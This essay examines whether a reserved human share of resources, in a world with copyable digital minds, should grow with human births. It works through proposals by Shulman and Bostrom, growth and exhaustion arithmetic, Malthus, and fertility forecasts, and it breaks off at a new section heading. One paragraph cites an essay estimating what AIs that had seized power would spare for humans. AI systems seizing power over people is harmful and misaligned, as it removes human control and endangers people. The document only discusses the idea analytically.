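# Whether humanity's share of resources should grow with its population

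## The proposed human share and the question of later births

Suppose a treaty guarantees a fixed stock of land, energy and matter to the ten billion people alive when it takes effect, and leaves everything else to AI systems. The people may pass their stock on to their descendants, who number twenty billion some generations later. Although nobody has broken the treaty or depleted the stock, each person's share has halved. The descendants can ask for a larger stock, accept smaller shares, or try to stop their population from doubling again.

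No such treaty exists. The idea comes from a small literature by philosophers, forecasters and writers on internet forums about how humans might live alongside AI systems far more capable than themselves. Some contributors worry that humans may become unable to support themselves by working, and think somebody should secure a share of resources for them before that happens.

The stock in the example is a human reserve, meaning land, energy, matter or wealth that a society sets aside for humans alone. It is also a fixed total, which stays the same size however many humans there are, so when the population doubled, each person's share halved. This reduction is called dilution. A per-head guarantee, which sets an amount for each person, would have doubled with the population. Whether humans have an entitlement to any of these resources is a separate question. An entitlement is a justified claim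 to resources that others have a duty to respect or supply, and a reserve can exist without one, for instance because the stronger party gives up almost nothing by providing it.

### Why digital minds might hold most resources

A digital mind is an AI system or an emulated brain (a computer model detailed enough to think as the original did) that computers can copy like other software and that may have moral status, meaning that its interests may count for its own sake. Copying would upset the division of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software can be copied exactly and very fast wherever there is hardware to run it, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the output pays for it. A copied mind also starts out fully formed, without the nine months of gestation and many years of growing up that a human needs.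 Digital minds could therefore multiply as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as humans would in several centuries.

Copies may also need fewer resources than humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold difference, and they think this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds in a shortage. Competition among so many workers could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to live on. A universal basic income might not help. If digital minds have an equal claim to it, each new copy reduces everyone's stipend, until no human can survive on it. If every person, human or digital, has one vote, the copies would also control taxation and property law. So humans might keep very little unless some rule gives them a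 share that doesn't depend on wages or votes.

How soon this could happen is very uncertain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems with outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals and a lasting personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. There could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though a 95% interval would span several orders of magnitude. In Shiller's most likely case, most of them are companions and assistants, and demand for these depends partly on how many humans there are, so growth is less extreme than it would be with runaway copying.

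In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) defined digital minds more strictly, as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and surveyed 67 experts. They asked how long after the creation of the first digital mind the combined capacity of all digital minds to fare well or badly would match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, though their median probability for any digital mind by that date was only 40%. A minority expected far slower growth, which raised the mean for a billion humans to about 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds likely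 or important. The survey is decent evidence that people who have thought about the subject take very fast growth seriously, but weak evidence for any particular number of years.

### The shares on offer

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Humans could receive everything, nothing, or 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, would find the 0.01% division about 99.99% as good as giving humans nothing. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it might also be 90% or more as desirable as giving humans everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's, and 0.01% of it would still be vast. Both sides therefore have reason to prefer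 the compromise to a gamble on all or nothing.

The 0.01% figure is an illustration, and nothing in the argument supports it over 0.1%. The two authors defend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, which is a weaker claim than saying that humans have a right to it.

Three years later the same pair put forward a list of minimum levels. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that all of humanity should get a significant slice of the benefits if things go well, and they offer three levels, with the case for each weaker than the one before:

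- everybody gets at least a "fantastically good life", with the option of developing into something more than human
- everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them
- "incumbent humanity" controls a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution

They put all this forward very tentatively and decline to endorse it officially.

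As a rough estimate, the accessible universe holds four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, so a quadrillionth of it would contain about 400,000 stars. If ten billion people each held a quadrillionth, together they would hold 0.001% of all resources. The 10% level would give them ten thousand times as much. In a world with ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds, humans would make up about 1% of the population, so a tenth of all resources would be ten times their proportional share. The 0.01% compromise would be a hundredth of their proportional share.

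The smallest share in the range is a place to live. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, proposes that humanity commit to protecting everyone now alive by walling off the Earth or the Solar System and reserving it for humans forever.

The promise is meant to let people reason about the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival. Keeping it would take one star system out of perhaps a septillion (a one followed by 24 zeros), by the post's estimate.

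*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another forum essay, considers AIs that have already seized power and estimates what share of resources they would give up by letting humans live. By its estimate, preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping humans only as uploads, minds that run on computers, might take closer to one trillionth. One commenter replied that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI with a slight liking for humans might like the galaxy more. Both points bear on whether AIs are likely to leave humans a reserve, but hardly at all on whether humans are entitled to one.

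A different design would give people property. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, people in the epilogue receive claims on galaxies that they may sell, so those who were already rich end up with most of them. The critique proposes forbidding such sales or leaving most of space unallocated for later rounds. It adds that the scenario's own supplement raises the possibility of releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

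The critique also gives a reason to doubt that a tiny share is nearly as good as a large one. Bigger houses soon stop making life better, but resources also buy years of life and thought, which may increase almost in proportion to what a person holds. If so, the 90% in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison is too optimistic, and dilution would leave people with fewer years of life as well as fewer luxuries.

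### What the proposals provide for children

The proposals differ in what they hold constant, which matters little on the first day and a good deal after some generations of growth.

| Proposal | Whole share, with ten billion people | Each person's part | Provision for later births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, compromise | 0.01% of resources | ten quadrillionths | none |
| Bostrom and Shulman, incumbent humanity | 10% of resources | 10,000 quadrillionths | none |
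| Bostrom and Shulman, amount for everybody | 0.001% of resources | one quadrillionth | total rises if "everybody" includes the newborn |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | one planet or star system | a ten-billionth of it | none; the promise is to people now alive |

"Incumbent humanity" could mean the people alive when the division takes place, or the human species for as long as it lasts. On the narrower reading, the 10% is divided by a closed roll, meaning that only people alive on a set date receive shares, which then pass to their heirs. On the wider reading, every newborn also gets a share, which slightly reduces everyone else's. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation, but they give no similar figure for people not yet born.

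The sanctuary proposal has a similar gap. The promise covers humans now alive, but the sanctuary stays reserved for humans forever, and the post does not explain who would live there later or how many humans it should hold.

Staged release leaves some resources for people born later, but a commenter on the critique objected that people could break the scheme by cloning themselves, or by reproducing very fast and raising offspring loyal to them. The critique's author suggested counting all the clones of one person as a single claimant. That may deal with cloning, but it does not settle what happens when one family has eight ordinary children and another has one.

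Bostrom and Shulman come closest to addressing the problem in a remark about AI reproduction. They write that, if AIs reproduce, a universal safety net would require regulations on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long ...". This wording implies that human reproduction raises the same difficulty, but much later.

### Limits on shares and limits on numbers

A share cap limits the total resources humans may hold but not their number, while a headcount cap limits the number of humans. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) gives a clear example of a share cap, though it isn't about AI. It argues for confining development to one eighth of the Solar System, because exponential growth creates problems that call for some limit. One eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times the Earth's estimated iron reserves, and may suffice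 for centuries. The rule restricts development, not births. A law that allowed no more than ten billion humans at any time would be a headcount cap, even if each of them could own a galaxy.

A reserve does not have to cap humanity's share either. Bostrom and Shulman's 10% is a minimum, and humans could hold more if they found a way to earn or buy it. In Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, the other 99.99% already has owners, so the human 0.01% is a minimum and, unless those owners sell or give some away, also a maximum.

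Combining a cap on humanity's share with a minimum for each person limits the population, even if no rule states a limit. If humans may hold at most *R*, and each must have at least *m*, there can be at most *R*/*m* people. Suppose the reserve in the opening example can give exactly twenty billion people the least that the treaty allows. Once the population reaches twenty billion, another birth would violate either the cap or the minimum, unless somebody dies or the reserve grows.

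### Three separate questions

The figures above only partly establish how much humans are owed, since several of them are bargains or costs rather than entitlements. Whether the amount owed rises with births depends on who holds the claim. If each person has a claim simply as a person, a newborn seems to have one too, but a birth need not enlarge a single claim held by humanity as a group. No figure for the human share can settle who has the authority to limit births.

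Someone may hold that humans are owed a tenth of all resources, that this fraction stays fixed however many humans there are, and that nobody may tell a couple how many children to have. That position is consistent, but it means each person's share shrinks as the population grows. Someone who also wants a decent minimum for every person has to accept either that humanity's share will grow or that births will be limited once the population reaches some size. The limit could come from parents' own restraint, from a human government, from the generation that signed the treaty, or from the digital minds that hold the remaining resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that restrictions they consider for digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans, and they offer a test for when such limits might be acceptable. A person could accept a limit of twenty billion that humans voted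 for themselves and still deny that digital minds had any right to impose the same limit as a condition of supplying resources.

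## How growth exhausts a fixed reserve

A population growing at a steady rate will eventually fill any reserve of fixed size, and enlarging the reserve delays this less than most people would guess. The English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus made the classic argument about growth and limits in 1798, and writers on the far future still debate his premises.

### Malthus's premises

Malthus began *First Essay on Population* with the postulates that people need food and that sexual desire will stay much as it is. He argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while the food supply grows arithmetically, by the same amount in every period. If population doubles every 25 years and food increases by its original amount in the same time, then after 225 years there are 512 times as many people and 10 times as much food. Malthus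 concluded that misery would check the population long before that.

*The Logic of the Malthusian*, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, restates the argument in terms of birth and death rates. While births outnumber deaths, the population grows, which lowers income per person until births equal deaths. Clark calls the income at that point subsistence income. It need not be close to starvation, because a population that has few children even when well off reaches this balance at a higher income.

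*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a blog essay by a historian of ancient Rome, compares Malthus's premises with the historical record. His conclusion follows from them, given unlimited time. But Malthus took his growth rate from Britain at the start of the demographic transition, when deaths had begun to fall and births had not, and so far no society has had such a burst of growth more than once. Food production did not grow by fixed steps either. New farming methods, trade, draft animals and mills kept raising the number of people who could be fed, and world population has risen more or less continuously since the beginnings of agriculture.

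Malthus's theory fits particular regions better. European wages came under pressure before the Black Death and often rose after it, as he would have expected, although travel and crowded cities probably contributed more to the deaths than hunger did.

Malthus's predictions failed for reasons that don't all apply to a human reserve. He was wrong about food because people kept finding ways to produce more of it. Under a treaty that fixes the total, people could use their stock better but couldn't add to it. He was also wrong about births, and that reason does apply, because a population that stops growing early enough would never use up its reserve. The historian adds that the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter. That is a good argument when explaining Roman living standards, but a much weaker one when drafting a guarantee meant to hold forever.

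### How long a reserve lasts

Let *N* be the number of people at the start, *g* their yearly growth rate, and *R* the number of people that the reserve can support at the agreed minimum. After *t* years there are *N*(1 + *g*)^*t* people. They double in number every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, which is about 70 years at 1% growth. They reach the limit after *T* years:

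*T* = ln(*R*/*N*) / ln(1 + *g*)

If ten billion people had a reserve with room for twenty billion, they would fill it in 70 years at 1% growth a year. A reserve 10,000 times larger, with room for 200 trillion, would take them about 995 years to fill, which is about 926 years longer.

The factor of 10,000 is the ratio of Bostrom and Shulman's 10% for humanity to the total share people would hold at their figure of a quadrillionth each. If humans had everything instead of a tenth, the reserve would last another 231 years.

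| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Years gained from a reserve 10 times larger | Years gained from a reserve 10,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 116 | 465 |
| 1% | 70 years | 231 | 926 |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 462 | 1,847 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 2,304 | 9,215 |

Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time until the reserve runs out, while multiplying the size of the reserve only adds a fixed number of years. Raising the minimum promised to each person makes it run out sooner. If the treaty promises each person a hundred times as much, the reserve supports a hundredth as many people and, at 1% growth, runs out 463 years earlier.

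The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, and ten thousand more years at that pace would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰, according to figures from the economist Robin Hanson quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. The galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to yield 10¹³⁰ times what the whole world produces today. Population growth faces the same limit, since ten billion people increasing at 1% a year would outnumber the galaxy's atoms in under 14,000 years. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) concluded that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which populations can grow.

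### Expansion into space

A treaty might let humans keep settling outward, so that their territory grows with their population. Readers debated this in the comments on *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One suggested that everybody could stay just ahead of the Malthusian trap if humans spread out faster than they multiplied. Another replied that the volume humans can reach grows at most as the cube of time, which exponential growth always overtakes.

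The cube comes from the formula for the volume of a sphere. Settlers who travel in all directions at a constant speed *v* reach a volume of (4/3)π(*vt*)³ after *t* years. The volume added per year, divided by the volume already reached, gives a yearly growth rate of 3/*t*. The speed cancels out, so faster ships make the sphere larger without changing its percentage growth, which is 1% in year 300, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000.

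Suppose that in year 300 the territory exactly meets the needs of a population growing at 1% a year. By year 1,000 the territory is 37 times larger and the population about 1,060 times larger, so each person has roughly one twenty-ninth as much as in year 300. This estimate is generous because it assumes that matter has the same density everywhere and that humans may take all of it, including whatever a treaty would leave to AI systems.

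### A population without deaths

If medicine or uploading put an end to death, nobody would ever vacate a share. Let the founding generation have *N* members, half of them women, and let each woman have *f* children over her whole life. The second generation then has *N*(*f*/2) members and the third has *N*(*f*/2)². Everybody is still alive, so the population is the sum of all the generations:

*N*(1 + *f*/2 + (*f*/2)² + …)

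When *f* is below two, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the sum of the generations converges to *N*/(1 − *f*/2). Starting from 10 billion founders, the population would level off at 20 billion if women had one child each, 40 billion at 1.5 children, 200 billion at 1.9 and 2 trillion at 1.99. A reserve with room for 40 billion people would therefore last forever at 1.5 children per woman, even if nobody died and no rule limited births.

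If couples have exactly two children, every generation is as large as the first, and the total grows without end, but only linearly. With thirty years between generations, a reserve with room for 10,000 times the founders would last about 300,000 years. Expansion into space at a steady speed could keep up indefinitely, because the volume reached grows with the cube of time. Above two children per couple, growth becomes exponential again. At 2.2, each generation is a tenth larger than the last, so the total eventually grows by about 0.3% a year.

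With ordinary mortality, a population holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman. Ending death barely lowers the fertility rate at which endless growth begins, but it makes the final population very sensitive to small differences in fertility just below two. The calculation also needs *f* to be a lifetime total, so it doesn't apply to people who stay fertile for thousands of years and have two more children every century.

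### Common pools and separate inheritances

All these formulas treat the population as a single group sharing one stock. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks at who pays for each new arrival. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, he imagines a world with many competing powers, little regulation and strong property rights, where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly. Wages collapse, and capital, including AI systems, earns all of an enormous total income. Humans who own capital become very rich, and those who own none depend on charity or redistribution.

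If humans, brain emulations and other AIs all receive resources from a common pool when they come into existence, those most inclined to reproduce will make up a growing share of the population, and the population will grow until the pool can support no more. This would happen much sooner with minds that can be copied. Bostrom proposes that parents instead provide for their offspring from their own resources.

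*Superintelligence 18* quotes one version of the bad outcome from the book, in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings" and generally can't afford the anti-ageing medicine and other marvels around them. The reading group's organiser doubts that this is likely, because humans with some capital should do well if nobody takes it from them and their population doesn't grow too much. That seems right for the first few generations, but it assumes away the population growth that would make them poor.

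Hanson is more pessimistic. Econlib (2009) quotes him as saying that median world income is about five times subsistence and rising, but must eventually fall, because people may learn to make people much faster or because economic growth will drop below feasible population growth. He also argues that if a tendency to have many children passes from parents to children, fast-growing families come to dominate however few they are at first. A group that makes up one person in a thousand and grows at 2% a year matches a majority that doesn't grow in about 350 years. Bostrom (2009) mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women had nine children on average and which kept growing although many members left.

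Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also on Econlib (2009), granted that people who have fewer children will become a small fraction of the population. But their descendants need not become fewer if the family doesn't fall below replacement, or poorer if their property is secure.

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post written in reply to Hanson, lists six ways to keep incomes above subsistence:

- a world government controls population everywhere
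- nations, or even families, with strong defences limit their own numbers and keep everybody else out
- countries that spend too much on raising people and too little on machines lose power, and either change course or fall to stronger rivals
- economic growth turns out to have no physical limit
- ideas that draw people away from having children keep winning
- disease, war or disaster regularly cuts the population

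Hanson answered that he was making best estimates, mostly about median income, and that strong defences might keep the median high in nations that limited their populations, but not in the world as a whole. A low world median matters less for a human reserve, because crowding among digital minds outside would not dilute human shares as long as the border held. But the border would not stop population growth inside it from diluting those shares.

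In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview, Patel asked Shulman, Bostrom's co-author, whether a Malthusian state is inevitable in the long run. Shulman thinks it isn't, because a civilisation could adopt norms that block selection for maximum reproduction, whereas organisms in nature multiply until hunger, fighting or disease stops them. Much depends on how the civilisation distributes property. A basic income shared equally with copied minds would fail for the reason he and Bostrom gave. If a tax on natural resources raises *B* and a mind costs *c* to run, copying stops at about *B*/*c* minds, so a larger *B* supports more minds but leaves each at the same bare minimum.

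If, however, individuals or jurisdictions hold their own endowments and cannot take each other's, those who multiply divide only what they have, and their neighbours lose nothing. If people each start with 400,000 stars (Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth) and every couple leaves everything to four children, each generation has half as much per person as the one before. After eighteen generations, each person has one or two stars. In a neighbouring community where couples have two children, each person still has 400,000.

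A human reserve that pays an equal dividend to every newborn is a common pool, though one that fills up more slowly. If the list of recipients is closed, the reserve becomes a set of separate endowments.

Shulman also considers a law that would require parents to give each child a minimum endowment and forbid them to have a child they could not endow. He is uneasy about going further and forbidding the creation of a mind that would live far better than anybody does today, merely because it would lower average wealth. Different jurisdictions could choose different balances between population and average wealth, but that would be hard to reconcile with continuous worldwide redistribution, and he leaves the conflict to politics.

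One reader of *Superintelligence 18* tried to combine redistribution with separate inheritances. Each lineage, however many copies it contained, would count as one unit with a fixed number of votes and one basic income. When another reader asked about children who grow up and want to leave, the proposer suggested a yearly quota for new units, tied to economic growth. This quota would still limit numbers, by restricting new claims instead of births. In the same discussion a commenter, apparently Hanson, argued that nobody can deliver universal abundance without strongly limiting population growth, so the abundance would be for those who already exist.

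### Whether more people would create more resources

More people also have more ideas, and some economists think this outweighs the crowding. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts both effects into one model. Output is *Y* = *A* · *F*(*N*, *K*, *E*), where *N* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *E* is natural resources and *A* is technology. Doubling labour, capital and resources would double output. But resources are fixed, so when only labour and capital double, output less than doubles and income per person falls. However, a larger population also ends up with a higher *A*, because people produce ideas that everybody can use at once.

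If capital grows in step with the population, a 1% larger population changes long-run income per person by about λ/β − φ per cent. Here λ is how strongly the number of people affects the flow of new ideas, β is how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates, and φ is the share of income that goes to natural resources. Eden and Kuruc put λ/β at about 0.3 and φ at about 0.03, so 1% more people would raise income per person by about 0.27%. The resource share has stayed below 5%, with no trend, over half a century in which world population doubled, and it would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result. Even if sustainable resource use were only half of today's, the share would rise that much only if labour and capital were very poor substitutes for natural resources.

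This is a good reason not to assume that a somewhat larger population would be poorer on today's Earth, but it has little bearing on a reserve that fills up over a thousand years. Eden and Kuruc assume that the population eventually stabilises, and they have "little confidence" in statements about much larger ones. If their figures held for a 10,000-fold increase, people would be twelve times richer, though each person's share of resources would be a ten-thousandth of what it was. At some point that share would be too small to keep a human body alive, and ideas could then help only by changing the body.

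The benefit also depends on people having the new ideas. Eden and Kuruc do not model AI researchers, but their equation can easily be adapted to include them. If AI systems produce all new ideas, human births no longer affect *A*, the term λ/β drops out, and 1% more humans makes each of them about 0.03% poorer. If humans still do some fraction *h* of the research, the gain from their ideas is roughly 0.3 × *h* percent. Humans would have to do about a tenth of all research for this gain to offset the 0.03% loss.

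Even the loss of 0.03% assumes that humans still do other useful work. If machines do all of it, as in Bostrom's scenario, an extra human adds nothing to output. If humans also live on a fixed fraction of that output, 1% more humans means about 1% less for each.

AI could still make humans richer without a rising birth rate. If it enabled the same reserve to support ten times as many people, exhaustion would come 231 years later at 1% annual population growth. Postponing exhaustion forever would require a 1% improvement every year from a limited number of atoms. If the population stayed the same size, every such improvement could go toward raising living standards.

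## Whether human numbers would in fact grow

Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. If it does, each person's share of a fixed total will eventually grow, and the exhaustion dates worked out above will never arrive.

As of November 2026, the United Nations' latest population projection is its 2024 revision. In that projection, the population rises from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). A reserve fixed in 2024 would therefore be worth about a fifth less per person by the peak.

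The population may peak sooner and at a lower level. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population steady, is about 2.1 in rich countries. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) put it nearer 2.2 for the whole world, because more children die young in poor countries. They think world fertility has probably just fallen below that level for the first time, and they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

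The UN also assumes some recovery where fertility is already very low. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's figures with a machine-learning forecast that runs to 2038. Of 44 populations that start below 1.5 children per woman, nine rise back above that level in the UN's figures and none do in the machine-learning forecast.

### After the peak

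The economists Spears and Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that once world population begins to fall, nothing will automatically stop the decline. The spike is the shape of world population on a graph covering thousands of years. The population was about a quarter of a billion a thousand years ago and may reach ten billion within decades. If birth rates stay low, it will then fall as steeply as it rose. Births may already have peaked, at 146 million in 2012, but the population is still growing because births still outnumber deaths.

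*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows a UN projection for each country until 2100. After that, it assumes that birth rates in every country move by 3% every five years until they reach a common long-run level, while life expectancy rises to 100. If the long-run birth rate is 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, the population falls below 1 billion in 2340 and halves again by 2380. At 1.4 children, it reaches 1 billion in 2370. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in these scenarios the total number ever born never goes much above 150 billion.

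A reserve large enough to give ten billion people a decent share would give one billion people ten times as much each. If fertility recovered to replacement, the population would level off but not grow again. Spears and colleagues find that it would settle at about 8 billion if the recovery began in 2125, and at 2 to 4 billion if the recovery began in 2175.

They present all this as what would happen *if* fertility stayed low, and attach no probabilities. The case that it will stay low rests mostly on the record so far. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) counts how many children women born in the same year eventually have, because yearly birth rates also change when women merely have their children earlier or later. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a blog discussion of the paper, quotes its main result, which is that this lifetime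 figure has at some point dropped below 1.9 in 24 countries and has not since returned to 2.1 in any of them.

That is good evidence about the next generation or two but much weaker evidence about 2340. The 24 countries went through the change at about the same time and under similar conditions, and few of them have had low fertility for long. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick give a more general reason for pessimism, which is that no economic force pulls fertility towards 2.1. Small changes in behaviour also move the average a lot, since children come in whole numbers. If half of all women have one fewer child, fertility drops by 0.5.

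Much longer lives would delay the decline but not prevent it. Spears and colleagues get very similar results with a life expectancy of 120 instead of 100. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, and generations are thirty years apart, then having everybody live to 160 instead of 80 would make the population at any later date about three times as large. It would therefore fall to any given size about 120 years later. The population would avoid decline only if people stopped dying, and even then, as calculated earlier, it would level off as long as couples had fewer than two children.

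### Whether high-fertility groups would take over

An average can hide a small group that keeps growing, and Hanson's fast-growing minority would catch up sooner if the majority were shrinking.

Suppose one person in a thousand, in a world of ten billion, belongs to a group that grows by 3% a year after subtracting those who leave, while everybody else declines by 0.5% a year. The group would be as large as the rest of the population after 200 years, when 1.03^*t* / 0.995^*t* reaches 999.

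| Year | Fast-growing group | Everybody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 billion | 9.99 billion | 10.0 billion |
| 100 | 0.19 billion | 6.05 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 150 | 0.84 billion | 4.71 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 200 | 3.69 billion | 3.67 billion | 7.4 billion |
| 250 | 16.2 billion | 2.9 billion | 19.0 billion |
| 300 | 71.0 billion | 2.2 billion | 73.2 billion |

For a century and a half, this world's population looks like the one in *After the Spike*. Then it starts growing again, and within another century it fills the reserve for twenty billion people from the report's opening example. So a long decline doesn't prove that dilution will never come. The scenario assumes the group keeps growing at 3%, which it may not be able to do.

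Collins and Page (2019) built the general argument into a population model in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Heritability here means that people from large families tend to have large families themselves, whether through genes or upbringing. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object that the model makes each generation's fertility depend only on that of the last and does not allow for changes in how many children people want. The model thus implies that fertility in rich countries should have risen over the past half-century, but it fell.

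Arenberg and colleagues offer a simple model with two types of women. A high-fertility woman has *F*<sub>H</sub> daughters on average, which is more than one, and a low-fertility woman has *F*<sub>L</sub>, which is less than one. A daughter of a high-fertility mother becomes a high-fertility adult with probability *p*. If nobody switches in the other direction, the high-fertility type shrinks whenever

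*p* × *F*<sub>H</sub> < 1

In words, it isn't enough for a group to have many children. It must have enough children who stay and do the same.

Their numerical example also lets some daughters switch the other way. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33, 25% of whom become high-fertility. In the long run about three-quarters of the women are high-fertility, yet the population still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. This refutes the claim that inherited fertility *guarantees* growth. But the population would grow if the share of high-fertility women's daughters who are also high-fertility were slightly higher, at 82% instead of 80%.

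So the dispute depends on how actual groups behave, and Arenberg and colleagues have a good deal of evidence about this. Using surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, they compare how many children women born in the early 1950s and women born in the late 1980s had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. In India, it fell in all 16 groups they formed by dividing women by region, religion, education and whether they live in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. Religious Americans also lose members, with the fraction of Americans who describe themselves as religious falling from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

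These categories are very broad, however, and the argument about takeover is about sects. A sect that made up one person in a thousand could triple in size without noticeably changing the size of any of them.

The obvious test is the Amish, a Protestant group in North America who avoid much modern technology, school their children only to about the age of fourteen and mostly marry each other. There are roughly 400,000 of them, and for decades their number has doubled about every twenty years, almost entirely through births. An Amish woman has about six children, three of them daughters, and about 85% of children join the church as adults. *p* × *F*<sub>H</sub> is therefore about 2.5, and the Amish would still grow if half of every generation left.

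The Amish would stop growing only if their way of life changed a lot. If women had 2.4 children each and 80% of those children stayed, each generation would be about 0.96 times the size of the last. This could happen, since fertility has fallen in nearly every large population that demographers have measured, and Amish families need farmland or trades that outsiders will pay for. But nobody has seen it happen, and it would have to happen to every such group to rule out growth in human numbers. Arenberg and colleagues concede that groups with high enough fertility and few enough leavers may still arise. The Amish seem to be one already, though any community would find it hard to keep its young people for two hundred years.

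### Money, work and AI

The treaty would also change the conditions under which people have children. It would give everybody an income without work, in a world where machines could do most jobs.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, children included, an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A newborn brings the household another dividend, as it would under a human reserve that pays per person. But the dividend is typically one or two thousand dollars, a small part of what a child costs, and Alaskan parents still have to earn a living. Even a clear rise in births after a payment would not show that families had become larger, because couples might be having the same children sooner. Geruso and Spears find that policies meant to raise birth rates can have large effects on a year's births without substantially changing how many children women have over their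 lives.

Much larger sums have not obviously worked either. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, Aris reports, yet its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. The rate might have fallen further without the money, but Singapore shows that a rich country can spend heavily on parents and remain very far from replacement. In a commentary summarised by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois also find no support in the data for the idea that fertility rebounds as societies develop.

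All of this evidence comes from places where most adults work for pay, and much of the cost of a child is the pay a parent gives up. AI could change that. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models an economy in which households choose how many children to have while firms invest in AI. In the main version of the model, AI makes workers more productive, wages rise, and people have slightly more children. Longer lives lead people to have fewer children, because they save for a longer retirement. AI lowers wages and fertility only if it replaces workers very easily, which Yango considers implausible on current estimates.

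The proposals for a human reserve are written for just that implausible case. One of Yango's equations suggests what a guaranteed income might do there. In the version with logarithmic utility, the number of children a household chooses is

*n* = *c* / (*κw*)

where *c* is the parents' consumption, *w* is the wage and *κ* is the fraction of working time that each child takes up. If the reserve kept *c* high while automation drove *w* towards zero, *n* would rise until the parents ran out of time.

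This pushes the equation well beyond what Yango uses it for, and it treats lost pay as the main cost of having a child. India gives reason to doubt that assumption. Spears and colleagues point out that its fertility has fallen below replacement even though women there start having children young and relatively few of them have paid jobs. They explain low fertility more broadly by arguing that the alternatives to having a child keep getting better. AI would presumably improve those alternatives too, since people who didn't need to work would have more ways to spend their time, and children would still take up a lot of it.

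On the other hand, machines might take over much of the drudgery of parenting. Spears and Geruso write that they might have had more children if parenting had been easier. Social conditions clearly affect birth rates, which they note are more than twice as high in France as in South Korea, although the law leaves pregnancy to free choice in both. Still, they doubt that AI, artificial wombs or longer lives would end the decline in any simple or automatic way, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick allow that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could overturn their forecast. Nobody has data on a society whose members are rich, idle and helped by capable machines, so I would not put much weight on a confident answer either way.

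Average behaviour may matter less than it seems, though, if the reserve is a common pool that gives every newborn an equal share. Amish parents now have to find land or a trade for each child. Such a reserve would remove that need, and with it the main material check on the fastest-growing families.

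## Whose claim it would be: possible children, parents or humanity as a group

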